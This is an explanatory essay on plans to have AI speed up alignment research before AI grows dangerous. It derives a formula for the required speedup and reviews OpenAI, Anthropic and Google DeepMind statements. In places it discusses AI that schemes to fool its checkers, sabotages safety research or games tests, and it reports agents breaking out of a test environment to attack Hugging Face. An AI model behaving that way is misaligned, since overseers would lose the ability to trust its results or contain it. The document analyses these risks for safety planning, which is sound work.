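# How much AI would have to speed up alignment research for early-window safety plans to work

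## What are early-window safety plans, and why do they need research to speed up?

An early-window safety plan is a proposal to have AI do much of the research needed to make advanced AI safe. The plan depends on AI systems becoming very useful to scientists some time before they become dangerous, and on people being able to use the useful systems to finish the safety work that the dangerous ones will require. The early window is the period when AI is useful enough to do much of this research and people can still trust it, or safely use it, to do so. Nobody knows how long the window will last. If it lasts only months or a few years, the research will have to go considerably faster than it has so far.

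The idea is mainstream among AI developers. In an October 2025 interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, published by 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin introduced it as the safety plan of every major AI company. Cotra largely agreed, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to rely on AI more and more for safety, though some are vaguer than others about when. OpenAI had built a research programme on the idea as early as 2023. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now lists building an automated AI researcher, and working through the alignment problem with it, as part of the company's first priority. One of his reasons is that the field has no satisfactory theory of how AI systems carry what they learned in training into new situations, and he doubts that people will find one soon without more powerful AI.

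Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and on testing whether they do. Pachocki thinks the ability to test alignment techniques is currently arguably more important than the techniques themselves. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on slowing AI development, describes it as training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Both kinds of research need the same scarce chips, which developers also use to serve customers, so computing power used for one is unavailable for the other.

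An AI is scheming when it pretends to be aligned in order to gain or keep the power to pursue other goals. An AI can misbehave without scheming, for instance by cheating on a coding test it cannot pass. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming more broadly, as any covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, whether or not the AI seeks power. It also allows that an AI can sometimes game its tests without scheming.

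Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also give a compact version of the plan, which they go on to criticise. Developers first build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. With the agents' help, they then gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and they automate more of the research with each generation. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand them the main responsibility. Agent 0 supplies the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. The hope is that if each step in capability is small, the current agent will be able to do the research needed to align the next one. The plan therefore depends on Agent 0 not scheming when the work begins.

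### What opens the window, and what closes it

The window opens gradually, as AI becomes useful for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, which would mean the window has already begun to open.

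Cotra is less sure that the two abilities come together. In an unlucky ordering she describes, AI systems become superb at AI research but at nothing else, not even very similar safety research. Developers would then see the danger coming for six months or a year but have no AI that could work on it. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, places AI that improves itself and AI that does alignment research at very similar points in technological development. If that is right, Cotra's unlucky ordering is less likely, but the same system that opens the window can also shorten it.

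The window closes when AI becomes able to scheme well enough to fool the people who check its work. From then on, any result it produces might be sabotage. Developers could carry on with the plan for some time afterwards without noticing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Cotra points out that the usual version of the plan does not assume the AI is trustworthy at the outset, so developers can either check everything, which slows the research, or stop checking and give the AI the power to take over.

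A less careful rival can also close the window by overtaking the developer that is trying to use it. A company that moves its AI labour from capabilities to alignment slows its own progress, and Cotra notes that doing this alone is against the company's narrow interest because a competitor could catch up. According to Pistillo and colleagues, as AI takes over more of the research process, the steps that people still perform account for more of the remaining delay, and removing each one brings a larger gain than the last. This adds to the pressure towards handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run further AI development and safety work. (Pistillo and colleagues use the word for the whole process of delegation, which is complete when no human remains in the loop.) A successful plan also ends in handoff, but only after someone has established that the AI can be trusted with that work.

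### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith generalized the idea in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He was then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. His model, which he explains most plainly in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, tracks two things that change over time. The "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI that a given developer has built. The "safety range" covers the levels of capability that the developer knows how to make safe. Very roughly, solving the alignment problem means keeping the frontier below the top of the range all the way to superintelligence.

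A feedback loop drives each line. In the capabilities loop, AI does capabilities research that produces more capable AI, which then does more and better research. At full strength, this loop causes rapid growth in AI ability, called an intelligence explosion. In the safety loop, developers do safety work with AI they can use safely, and the results let them safely use stronger AI for more safety work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to either outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If capabilities research gets vast amounts of fast AI labour while alignment research still depends on slow, scarce human labour, he expects the frontier to leave the safety range quickly unless developers hold back a great deal. Some critics deny that a comparable safety loop exists.

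His safety loop includes more than alignment research. AI could also help forecast and measure risks, harden computer systems against attack, and verify agreements between rival developers. So AI labour could lengthen the window as well as do safety work during it.

Carlsmith calls the most favourable stretch of AI development the "sweet spot". During it, AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically, if people can get them to do it, but they have no workable way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. This second condition is about what the systems can do, so it holds even if they are hostile. Carlsmith calls the next stage the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower people and people rely on them to choose not to. Safety work can continue there only if alignment has advanced far enough to justify that reliance. The early window can therefore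 outlast the sweet spot if people make enough progress on alignment during the sweet spot.

He sees a case for saving any slowdown for the sweet spot, because AI labour can then use the extra time, but he does not think the case is decisive. Practising restraint early may make it easier later, and he grants that people have good reason to distrust a developer who promises to race ahead until the danger is close and then slow down.

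Carlsmith also doubts that developers will spend long in the sweet spot. It may not exist at all, because AI may become able to overpower people at the same time as it becomes able to transform safety research, or even earlier. The sweet spot may also be so narrow, compared with the speed of progress, that developers pass through it before they can make much use of it. Or it may last a decent length of time, but people may fail to get the useful work out of the AI.

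Some critics reject the plan's basic premise. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) calls fully automating alignment research close to a contradiction in terms, because creating the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people do, and nobody could correct it afterwards. Carlsmith reports that in early 2024 the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted people to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

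Carlsmith replies to the charge of contradiction in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the essay that followed. He sets a more modest target than superintelligence, an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build this AI and would then have fast help with the rest. People could also keep supervising it, so its arrival need not be a handoff. This answers the charge fairly well, though people would still need to get the first trusted AI researcher right.

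Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research will not scheme, especially if they arrive soon and resemble the models of April 2025, which he thought quite unlikely to be scheming. The tests that Pistillo and colleagues describe make such a judgement harder to confirm in late 2026. Carlsmith also reports an opposing view that any AI capable of serious science would scheme by default. If that view is correct, the window is limited to research that people can verify without trusting the AI that did it.

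John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to the model itself in the comments under Carlsmith's first essay. He accepted the single scale of capability as an obvious oversimplification that a toy model may make, but he was more bothered by the safety range. Safety depends on much besides capability, he argued, and "can safely deploy" has several meanings. It could mean what a company could deploy if it did everything right by the best current understanding, which in his view no company of more than about ten people ever does in a new field. It could also mean what the company could deploy given its real failures of coordination, or what it can in practice aim for and survive. He also asked whose lines the model tracks, since humanity's survival depends on every developer's. Finally, he doubted that the lines are distinct enough to be worth separating, because most interventions move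 both.

Carlsmith replied that his earlier writing names several of these complications, including that there are many developers, that capability has many dimensions, and that there is a gap between what a developer can do safely and what it would do. He had tried more complex models but preferred the simple one. He still found it natural to think that risk rises as the frontier advances and that safety has to keep up.

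That defence is fair for the model as a picture of the problem, but weaker for anyone who wants to calculate with it, because each of Wentworth's readings of the safety range gives a different amount of work to finish. Pachocki's account supports Wentworth's doubt about separating the lines. He writes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been very intertwined with general progress in AI, and gives the example of using human feedback in training, which was key to the early AI assistants.

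### Why the plan implies a number

Anyone who expects an early-window plan to succeed is assuming that the remaining alignment work can be finished before the window closes. If that work would take people twelve years without AI's help and the window lasts eighteen months, alignment research must move eight times as fast on average. This factor, the years of work divided by the years available, is the required speedup. A 10x speedup means ten years of progress in one year, which is different from having ten times as many researchers, human or artificial, because experiments and computing power also limit how fast a field can go.

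Most early-window plans don't estimate how much alignment work is needed or how long the window will last, but any claim that AI will help "enough" implies that the speedup will exceed the ratio of the work to the window. This speedup is an average over the whole window, so it isn't enough for AI to become very fast by the end. If alignment research runs at only twice its old speed for the first nine of those eighteen months, it has to run at fourteen times its old speed for the other nine to reach the required average of eight.

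Even a large speedup of alignment research may be too small, because the same AI would also speed up capabilities research. Cotra said that the plan needs a window of at least six months or a year, and that it fails if AI goes from useful to vastly superhuman in days or weeks. She also said the capabilities progress people had expected over ten years, or even thirty, might come in a year or two once AI automates the research.

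Developers have acknowledged the problem. OpenAI says that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace. Pachocki warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants companies to slow capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. But according to Wiblin, at the time of Cotra's interview no company had committed to moving a specific share of its AI labour to protective work when the time came.

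Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls the companies' plans for accelerating safety research with AI "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland does not believe that people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The time needed depends on how much work remains and how much AI speeds it up. For example, if twelve years of work remain at the current pace and AI triples that pace, the window has to stay open for four years.

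## How is the required speedup calculated?

The examples so far assumed a fixed window length. The formula below also accounts for faster capabilities research shortening the window. It is a simplification made for this explanation.

Let A be the alignment work that researchers must finish before the window closes, and let K be the capability progress between the window's opening and its close. Both are in years at today's pace, which the formula treats as the pace without AI's help, although researchers already get some. If A = 10, alignment researchers would need ten years at that pace. If K = 3, capabilities researchers would take three years to get from the AI that opens the window to the AI that closes it.

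Let C be the capabilities speedup. If C is 10, three years of capability progress take three tenths of a year. Finally, let D be any added delay, in calendar years, during which alignment research carries on but AI gets no closer to the dangerous level. A pause would be one example. The window then lasts K/C + D years, and

**required speedup = A / (K/C + D)**

The K/C part has a precedent in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would need to get from one AI milestone to the next without AI's help, then divides that time by a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The human-only times assume a fixed number of researchers and supply of chips, and they allow for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out.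 A and K need the same allowance, so if the last parts of alignment are the hardest, A should include the extra years they would take.

Their multiplier covers only software progress, meaning better algorithms and data. Developers also improve AI by training it with more computing power, and AI researchers can do less to speed that up. C has to be the speedup of all capability progress, which will usually be smaller than the speedup of software research.

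### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that A = 10 and K = 3, though published estimates of both vary a great deal. If AI doesn't speed up capabilities research at all (C = 1) and nobody adds a delay, the window lasts three years and alignment research has to go 3.3 times as fast as it does today. If C = 10 instead, the window lasts 3.6 months and alignment research has to go 33 times as fast. The required speedup is ten times larger only because researchers have a tenth of the time to do the same work.

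A six-month delay lengthens the 3.6-month window to 9.6 months and cuts the required speedup from 33x to 12.5x. If capabilities research were slow enough that the window lasted three years, the same delay would lengthen it to three and a half years and cut the requirement only from 3.3x to 2.9x. A guaranteed delay also limits how high the requirement can go, because the window can never be shorter than the delay. With six months guaranteed, ten years of work never require more than a 20x speedup, however fast capabilities research becomes.

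Work that people finish before the window opens reduces A by the same amount. Two years of this work would lower the required speedup in the fast case from 33x to 27x, or from 12.5x to 10x with the six-month delay.

### Why a target such as "10x" means little by itself

Without a delay, the required speedup is A × C / K. Dividing by C gives a condition on the ratio between the two speedups:

**alignment speedup / capabilities speedup ≥ A / K**

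In the example, the ratio of the alignment speedup to the capabilities speedup has to be at least 3.3. If AI makes capabilities research three times as fast, it has to make alignment research ten times as fast. If it makes capabilities research 30 times as fast, alignment research has to go 100 times as fast.

In the example, a 10x speedup of alignment research would therefore be enough if C were 3 or less, but far too little if C were 10. With a six-month delay it would be enough up to C = 6, and with a one-year delay at any C. Whether a target speedup is high enough depends mostly on how fast capabilities advance and how long the delay lasts, so a target given without estimates of both is incomplete.

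More capable AI doesn't help if it speeds up both fields equally. The ratio is then 1, and alignment researchers will have done only three of the ten years of work when the window closes, whether it lasted three years or a week. But if only two years of alignment work remain and K is still 3, alignment research can go a third slower than capabilities research and still finish in time. Much of the disagreement about early-window plans is about whether A is larger or smaller than K, even when people argue in terms of speedups.

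### Speedups that grow during the window

So far each speedup has been an average over the whole window, but both are likely to rise as AI improves. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI can do all the research that improves AI, progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. They expect limited chips for experiments and months-long training runs to slow this acceleration, but not necessarily stop it.

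If the speedups change over time, the work has to be added up month by month. In a month at 6x, researchers do six months' worth of work. The window closes when total capability progress reaches K, and the plan succeeds if total alignment work has reached A by then. The table shows an invented case with the same values as before, A = 120 months and K = 36 months. The capabilities speedup starts at 1x and rises by one each month, and the alignment speedup is always twice that.

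| Month | Capabilities speedup | Capability progress so far (months at today's pace) | Alignment speedup | Alignment work so far (months at today's pace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1x | 1 | 2x | 2 |
| 2 | 2x | 3 | 4x | 6 |
| 4 | 4x | 10 | 8x | 20 |
| 6 | 6x | 21 | 12x | 42 |
| 8 | 8x | 36 | 16x | 72 |

The window closes after eight months, so finishing ten years (120 months) of work requires an average speedup of 120/8, or 15x. Alignment research is faster than 15x by the last month, but it averages only 9x over the window and finishes 72 of the 120 months of work. The last two months supply 30 of those 72.

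The timing of a delay therefore matters. Suppose the developer stops capabilities research for three months at the end of month eight, while alignment research continues at 16x. That adds 48 months of work, which equals the shortfall. The same delay at the end of month one, when alignment research runs at 2x, would add only six months. Carlsmith's case for saving a slowdown until AI is useful depends on the same arithmetic.

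A rising speedup also makes it risky to calculate the window from C on the day it opens. In one step of their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of four years for people working alone to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, unless the first coder already was one. They put the progress multiplier at 5 at the start of this step and 25 at the end. Four years at 5x would take almost ten months. Their simulation, in which the multiplier rose along the way, gave a median of under four. (They have since replaced this forecast with a newer model, but the method of adding up progress at a changing rate doesn't depend on its numbers.)

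### From more labour to faster research

Claims about AI's usefulness are often about labour. For example, a claim that AI does the work of ten researchers for every human one implies a labour multiplier of roughly ten. Converting that multiplier into a speedup requires accounting for the limits set by computing power.

Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas production function for this:

**output = labour^a × compute^(1−a)**

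The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and is an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. Here the output is research progress per month, so at a = 0.5, one per cent more labour gives about half a per cent more progress.

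If compute stays fixed, the speedup is the labour multiplier raised to the power a. Ten times the labour gives a speedup of about 3.2x at a = 0.5 and 6.3x at a = 0.8. The labour multiplier needed for each of the earlier examples is therefore its speedup raised to the power 1/a.

| Required speedup | Labour multiplier needed at a = 0.5 | Labour multiplier needed at a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | 11x | 4.5x |
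| 12.5x | 156x | 24x |
| 33x | about 1,100x | 80x |

Multipliers in the hundreds are hard to reach while people still do part of the work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work goes 1/(1−f) times as fast. AI that does 90% of the tasks can multiply labour by ten at most. To multiply it by 1,100, AI would have to do more than 99.9% of the tasks.

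Nobody has measured the exponent *a* well. Ryan Greenblatt's best guess for capabilities research, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is 0.55, and he finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, ten times the labour would give a speedup of 2x to 5x. METR's note assumes a lower labour share, between 0.12 and 0.35, but describes its inputs as basically educated guesses.

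Alignment research may need less compute than capabilities research. If so, its exponent would be higher, and extra labour in both fields would favour alignment, but the advantage could still be too small. With a = 0.8 for alignment and 0.5 for capabilities, ten times the labour in each gives a ratio of 2. AI would have to multiply labour in both fields by about 55 to reach the worked example's ratio of 3.3.

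A developer can also give alignment researchers more chips. At a = 0.5, ten times the labour with four times the compute gives a 6.3x speedup, compared with 3.2x without the extra compute. If the chips come from capabilities research, moving them also helps by lowering C.

#### What counts as labour

Greenblatt's exponent applies to what he calls serial labour acceleration, in which the same employees do everything several times faster. Having several times as many employees is much less useful, so a company that runs ten AI copies for every researcher can't put ten into the formula.

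Kwa (2026), also from METR, converts a coding productivity figure into a much smaller speedup in AI progress. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function for the researcher's own output gives a 2.8-fold increase. Applying Greenblatt's exponent to that increase makes research 1.77 times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which extra research labour doesn't speed up in his model, so capability progress as a whole would be about 1.5 times as fast. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and he thinks the extra code may be wordier or less useful than the old. But his steps are in the right order for getting from a productivity figure to C.

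#### When more labour stops helping

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Many economists would expect a limit instead, since a researcher who has planned every worthwhile experiment still has to wait for chips to run them. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates how low that limit might be. If labour and compute are equally important at the start and compute stays fixed, one common assumption about how poorly labour substitutes for compute limits the speedup to 6x, even with unlimited labour. The economic estimates he cites put the limit anywhere from about 2x to about 100x.

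If no amount of AI labour could speed up either field by more than 6x, the developer in the worked example would have to add a delay of at least 14 months. Capabilities research at full speed would close the window in six months, and completing ten years of alignment work in that time would require a 20x speedup.

The evidence on whether such a cap exists is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), fitted two models to data from AI companies and got opposite answers about whether labour can readily replace compute. The result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes as unclear. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right function, because it depends on how AI researchers differ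 from human ones. Greenblatt thinks the function is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The conversion is therefore reasonable for a labour multiplier of five or ten, but not much better than a guess for the multiplier of 1,100 in the table.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all years of alignment work as equal, but research progress also depends on what the work is. If the missing piece is a new idea, a thousand competent experiments may not supply it. AI also makes it easy to produce work that hardly matters. Kwa reports that people at METR now generate plenty of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. An alignment team could likewise appear to have sped up a lot by producing more work of little value.

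The formula also assumes that the results are reliable. If researchers have to throw away a fifth of what the AI produces, a required speedup of 12.5x becomes 15.6x before checking. Failing to notice faulty work is more dangerous, because researchers would then think they had ten years' worth of research when they had less, and would go ahead with a more powerful system too early. A scheming AI could cause this deliberately.

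Some of the work may also have to wait for stronger models. Suppose that four of the ten years of alignment work consist of studying behaviour that appears only in the last third of the capability progress. At C = 10, that third lasts about five weeks, so the four years of work would need a 40x speedup, compared with an average of 33x for the whole window. Starting early can't help with this part because the behaviour hasn't appeared yet. A six-month delay would cut the 40x to 6.7x, but only if it came after the stronger models existed and while people could still use them safely.

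## What speedups and deadlines have AI developers stated?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written about using AI for alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given dates, and OpenAI once promised a share of its computing power. None of the statements below gives a forecast or target for how much AI will speed up alignment research. Most of the dates concern when AI will be able to do research, so they help to show when the window opens. The formula also depends on how long the window stays open and how much work people have to finish before it closes.

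A promised share of resources helps predict whether alignment research will reach the required speed, though it isn't an input to the formula. At a = 0.5, quadrupling an alignment team's computing power doubles its pace if its labour stays the same.

### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which put the deadline in mid-2027. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike explained that the team would train "a roughly human-level alignment researcher that can work automatically" and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. A key part of the team's job was therefore to align the automated researcher.

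OpenAI's four-year deadline comes closest of all the developers' dates to what the formula requires, because it was a deadline for finishing the work. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many years of work remained. If ten years of work remained at the field's ordinary pace, the field had to move 2.5 times as fast on average. The AI itself would have had to provide a larger speedup, because the team had to build the automated researcher first. If that took three years, with the field moving at its ordinary pace in the meantime, the AI would have had one year to do the other seven years of work, a 7x speedup. If it took three and a half years, the rest of the work would have required a 13x speedup.

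OpenAI also promised the programme 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, so the programme's share of the total would shrink if OpenAI acquired more. If a company doubles its computing power every year, a fifth of what it starts with is 1.25% of what it has four years later.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. Outsiders could not check this while the programme was running. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use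 their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures, which would have made a broken promise visible within months.

### OpenAI's research intern and automated AI researcher

OpenAI set new dates in October 2025. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that Altman, the company's chief executive, expected an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the second date as March 2028. Unlike the Superalignment deadline, these dates are for building a tool for AI research in general.

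OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first date, by its own measurements and its own definition of an intern. It also reported that in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That fits the definition, which describes an intern working under human direction, but it means supervisors still spend a good deal of time on the intern's work.

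According to the same report, OpenAI's research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It is therefore not a speedup figure, and OpenAI itself expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its usage figures. The company doesn't give separate figures for alignment research.

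OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is still March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI wants it "to further progress on deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. So the company no longer has a separate date for automating alignment research, and expects one system to speed up both fields.

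March 2028 is therefore more like the start of the window than its end. Suppose that ten years of alignment work remained in September 2026, that AI makes the work go 1.5 times as fast until March 2028, and that the automated researcher then raises the speedup to 10x. About two and a quarter years of work would be finished by March 2028, and the rest would take another nine months. If the same system also made capabilities research ten times as fast, those nine months would bring almost eight years of capability progress. The earlier worked example allowed only three years of progress before the window closed. On these assumptions, OpenAI would have to hold capabilities back for most of the time its automated researcher was doing the alignment work.

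OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a pause in some of the company's training that summer. OpenAI has since said that it would slow or stop again if it found the risk unacceptable. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Each statement implies some value of D, the added delay, but "much longer" could mean three months or two years.

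The amount of work is just as vague. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that "this requires more technical work". OpenAI doesn't say how much more, so we can infer only that A is greater than zero.

OpenAI has not replaced the 2023 promise with a new percentage either. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety, and OpenAI says that it continues to "invest aggressively in alignment research". The 20% figure in its August statement is an estimate of the computing power needed to monitor AI systems, as a proportion of the computing power used to run those systems. It covers the monitoring of today's models and does not renew the 2023 promise. Perhaps the best evidence of OpenAI's priorities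 comes from Pachocki, who thinks the company could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on that. He says it has not prioritised this because automated AI research and automated alignment research are more urgent, but he doesn't say how the company divides its effort between those two.

### Anthropic

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* in 2024 as a personal view of what the company would have to get right. He divides the future into three chapters. In the first, AI can't yet replace human researchers. In the second, it could take over any job people can do remotely, including AI research, and it greatly speeds up both capabilities and safety work. In the third, the best models are broadly superhuman.

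Bowman assigns different alignment work to each of the first two chapters. By the time AI can automate large parts of research, developers need to have largely worked out how to train those particular systems to behave well. Before the second chapter ends, they must have "fully, perfectly solved the core challenges of alignment" or a related problem almost as hard. He expects that if adequate safeguards exist for superhuman models, it will probably be because AI greatly sped up safety research during the second chapter.

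Bowman's early-window plan gives the order of work but doesn't say how long the second chapter will last or how much AI has to accelerate the research. He thinks the kind of AI that the second chapter involves will probably arrive this decade if it is possible at all. Since he expects AI to speed up both safety and capabilities research, his plan depends on the ratio between the two speedups. He also makes staying close to the frontier perhaps Anthropic's top priority in the first chapter, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. Staying close gives Anthropic access to the AI it needs for the research, but it also commits the company to keeping up with other developers' capabilities work.

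In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI research. Anthropic is preparing for this as a possibility, while OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, so the earlier date doesn't show that Anthropic expects to get there first. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to Lermen (2026).

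Anthropic's roadmap has no goal for automating alignment research. Until October 2026, its alignment goal was about checking that models follow Claude's Constitution, the company's document on how Claude models should behave. Anthropic then retired that goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. It has promised to publish more of its thinking but hasn't given a date. The security, monitoring and policy goals have dates from December 2026 to July 2027.

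This gap matters because another Anthropic commitment depends on the roadmap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap once a model reaches the policy's threshold for automated research. If a model reached that threshold now, Anthropic would have dated goals for guarding its models but none for aligning them.

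EgoistAI's *Anthropic's Safety Roadmap*, a weak secondary source, describes that threshold as AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. If this is right, Anthropic's threshold is a capabilities speedup (C) of 2. The worked example's three years of capability progress would then take 18 months, and fitting ten years of alignment work into that window would require a 6.7x speedup. The real requirement would probably be higher, because C would keep rising after the model crossed the threshold.

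Anthropic reports one large speedup in safety work. It built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with a programme that paid outsiders to find weaknesses. In all 24 comparisons, the system matched or beat the best human submission. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks to months. If "weeks to months" means two weeks to three months, the system was 7 to 90 times as fast. But an attack on a filter either gets through or it doesn't, so the system could quickly test which ideas worked. Much of alignment research has no such test, so this speedup is poor evidence for a speedup of the whole field.

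Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up with models that help to build their successors, and whether models can give alignment researchers the same help. After a later experiment, Anthropic wrote that automating one kind of alignment training "could become practical in the near term". The technical report on that experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI at all. If so, a developer that set a target speedup would struggle to tell whether it had reached it.

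The most useful numbers come from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is an estimate of D. He also gave a rough idea of how little time might be left without that extra time. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that summer and attacked the company Hugging Face, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

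Amodei was describing a very costly disaster, which isn't the same as AI becoming able to fool the people who check its work. But if his 6 to 12 months stands in for the window without a delay, ten years of alignment work would need a speedup of 10x to 20x. A delay of a year or two would lower this to between 3.3x and 6.7x. Whether the delay is enough depends on how much work remains, which Amodei doesn't estimate. If thirty years of work remains, the required speedup is at least 10x even with the delay.

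Amodei returned to the subject in a new essay on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed some training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Such a limit would affect C directly, and every developer would have to obey it. On resources, Amodei says only that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI risks, which covers much more than alignment research.

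### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible. It also considers a feedback loop in which AI automates research and speeds up its own development, leaving people very little calendar time to notice problems and react. According to the paper, AI may then have to do more of the safety work too.

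The paper sets no target speedup, but it does compare the speedup of safety work with that of capabilities, which the other developers mostly avoid doing. In a later summary, its lead author, Rohin Shah, said that if AI greatly accelerates capabilities, AI-driven safety work could bring a matching acceleration in safety. In the formula, matching means a ratio of 1, which is enough only if A is no larger than K. In the worked example, A is ten years and K is three, so a ratio of 1 falls well short.

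Shah disputes the common claim that every company's safety plan is to have AI do the alignment research, and says it is wrong about Google DeepMind. He compares AI-driven alignment research to hiring. There is a lot of work to do, and more workers can do more of it. He wants to hire the most competent people he can, including people more competent than he is, and accepts that some may be disruptive or may produce work that looks good only because he is bad at judging it. He thinks these risks are more severe with AI. But he says nobody would describe his safety plan as "hire people and have them do the work", and he considers the same description of AI research equally misleading. The paper discusses AI-driven safety research among its background assumptions, while its section on misalignment covers methods such as using AI to help people supervise AI.

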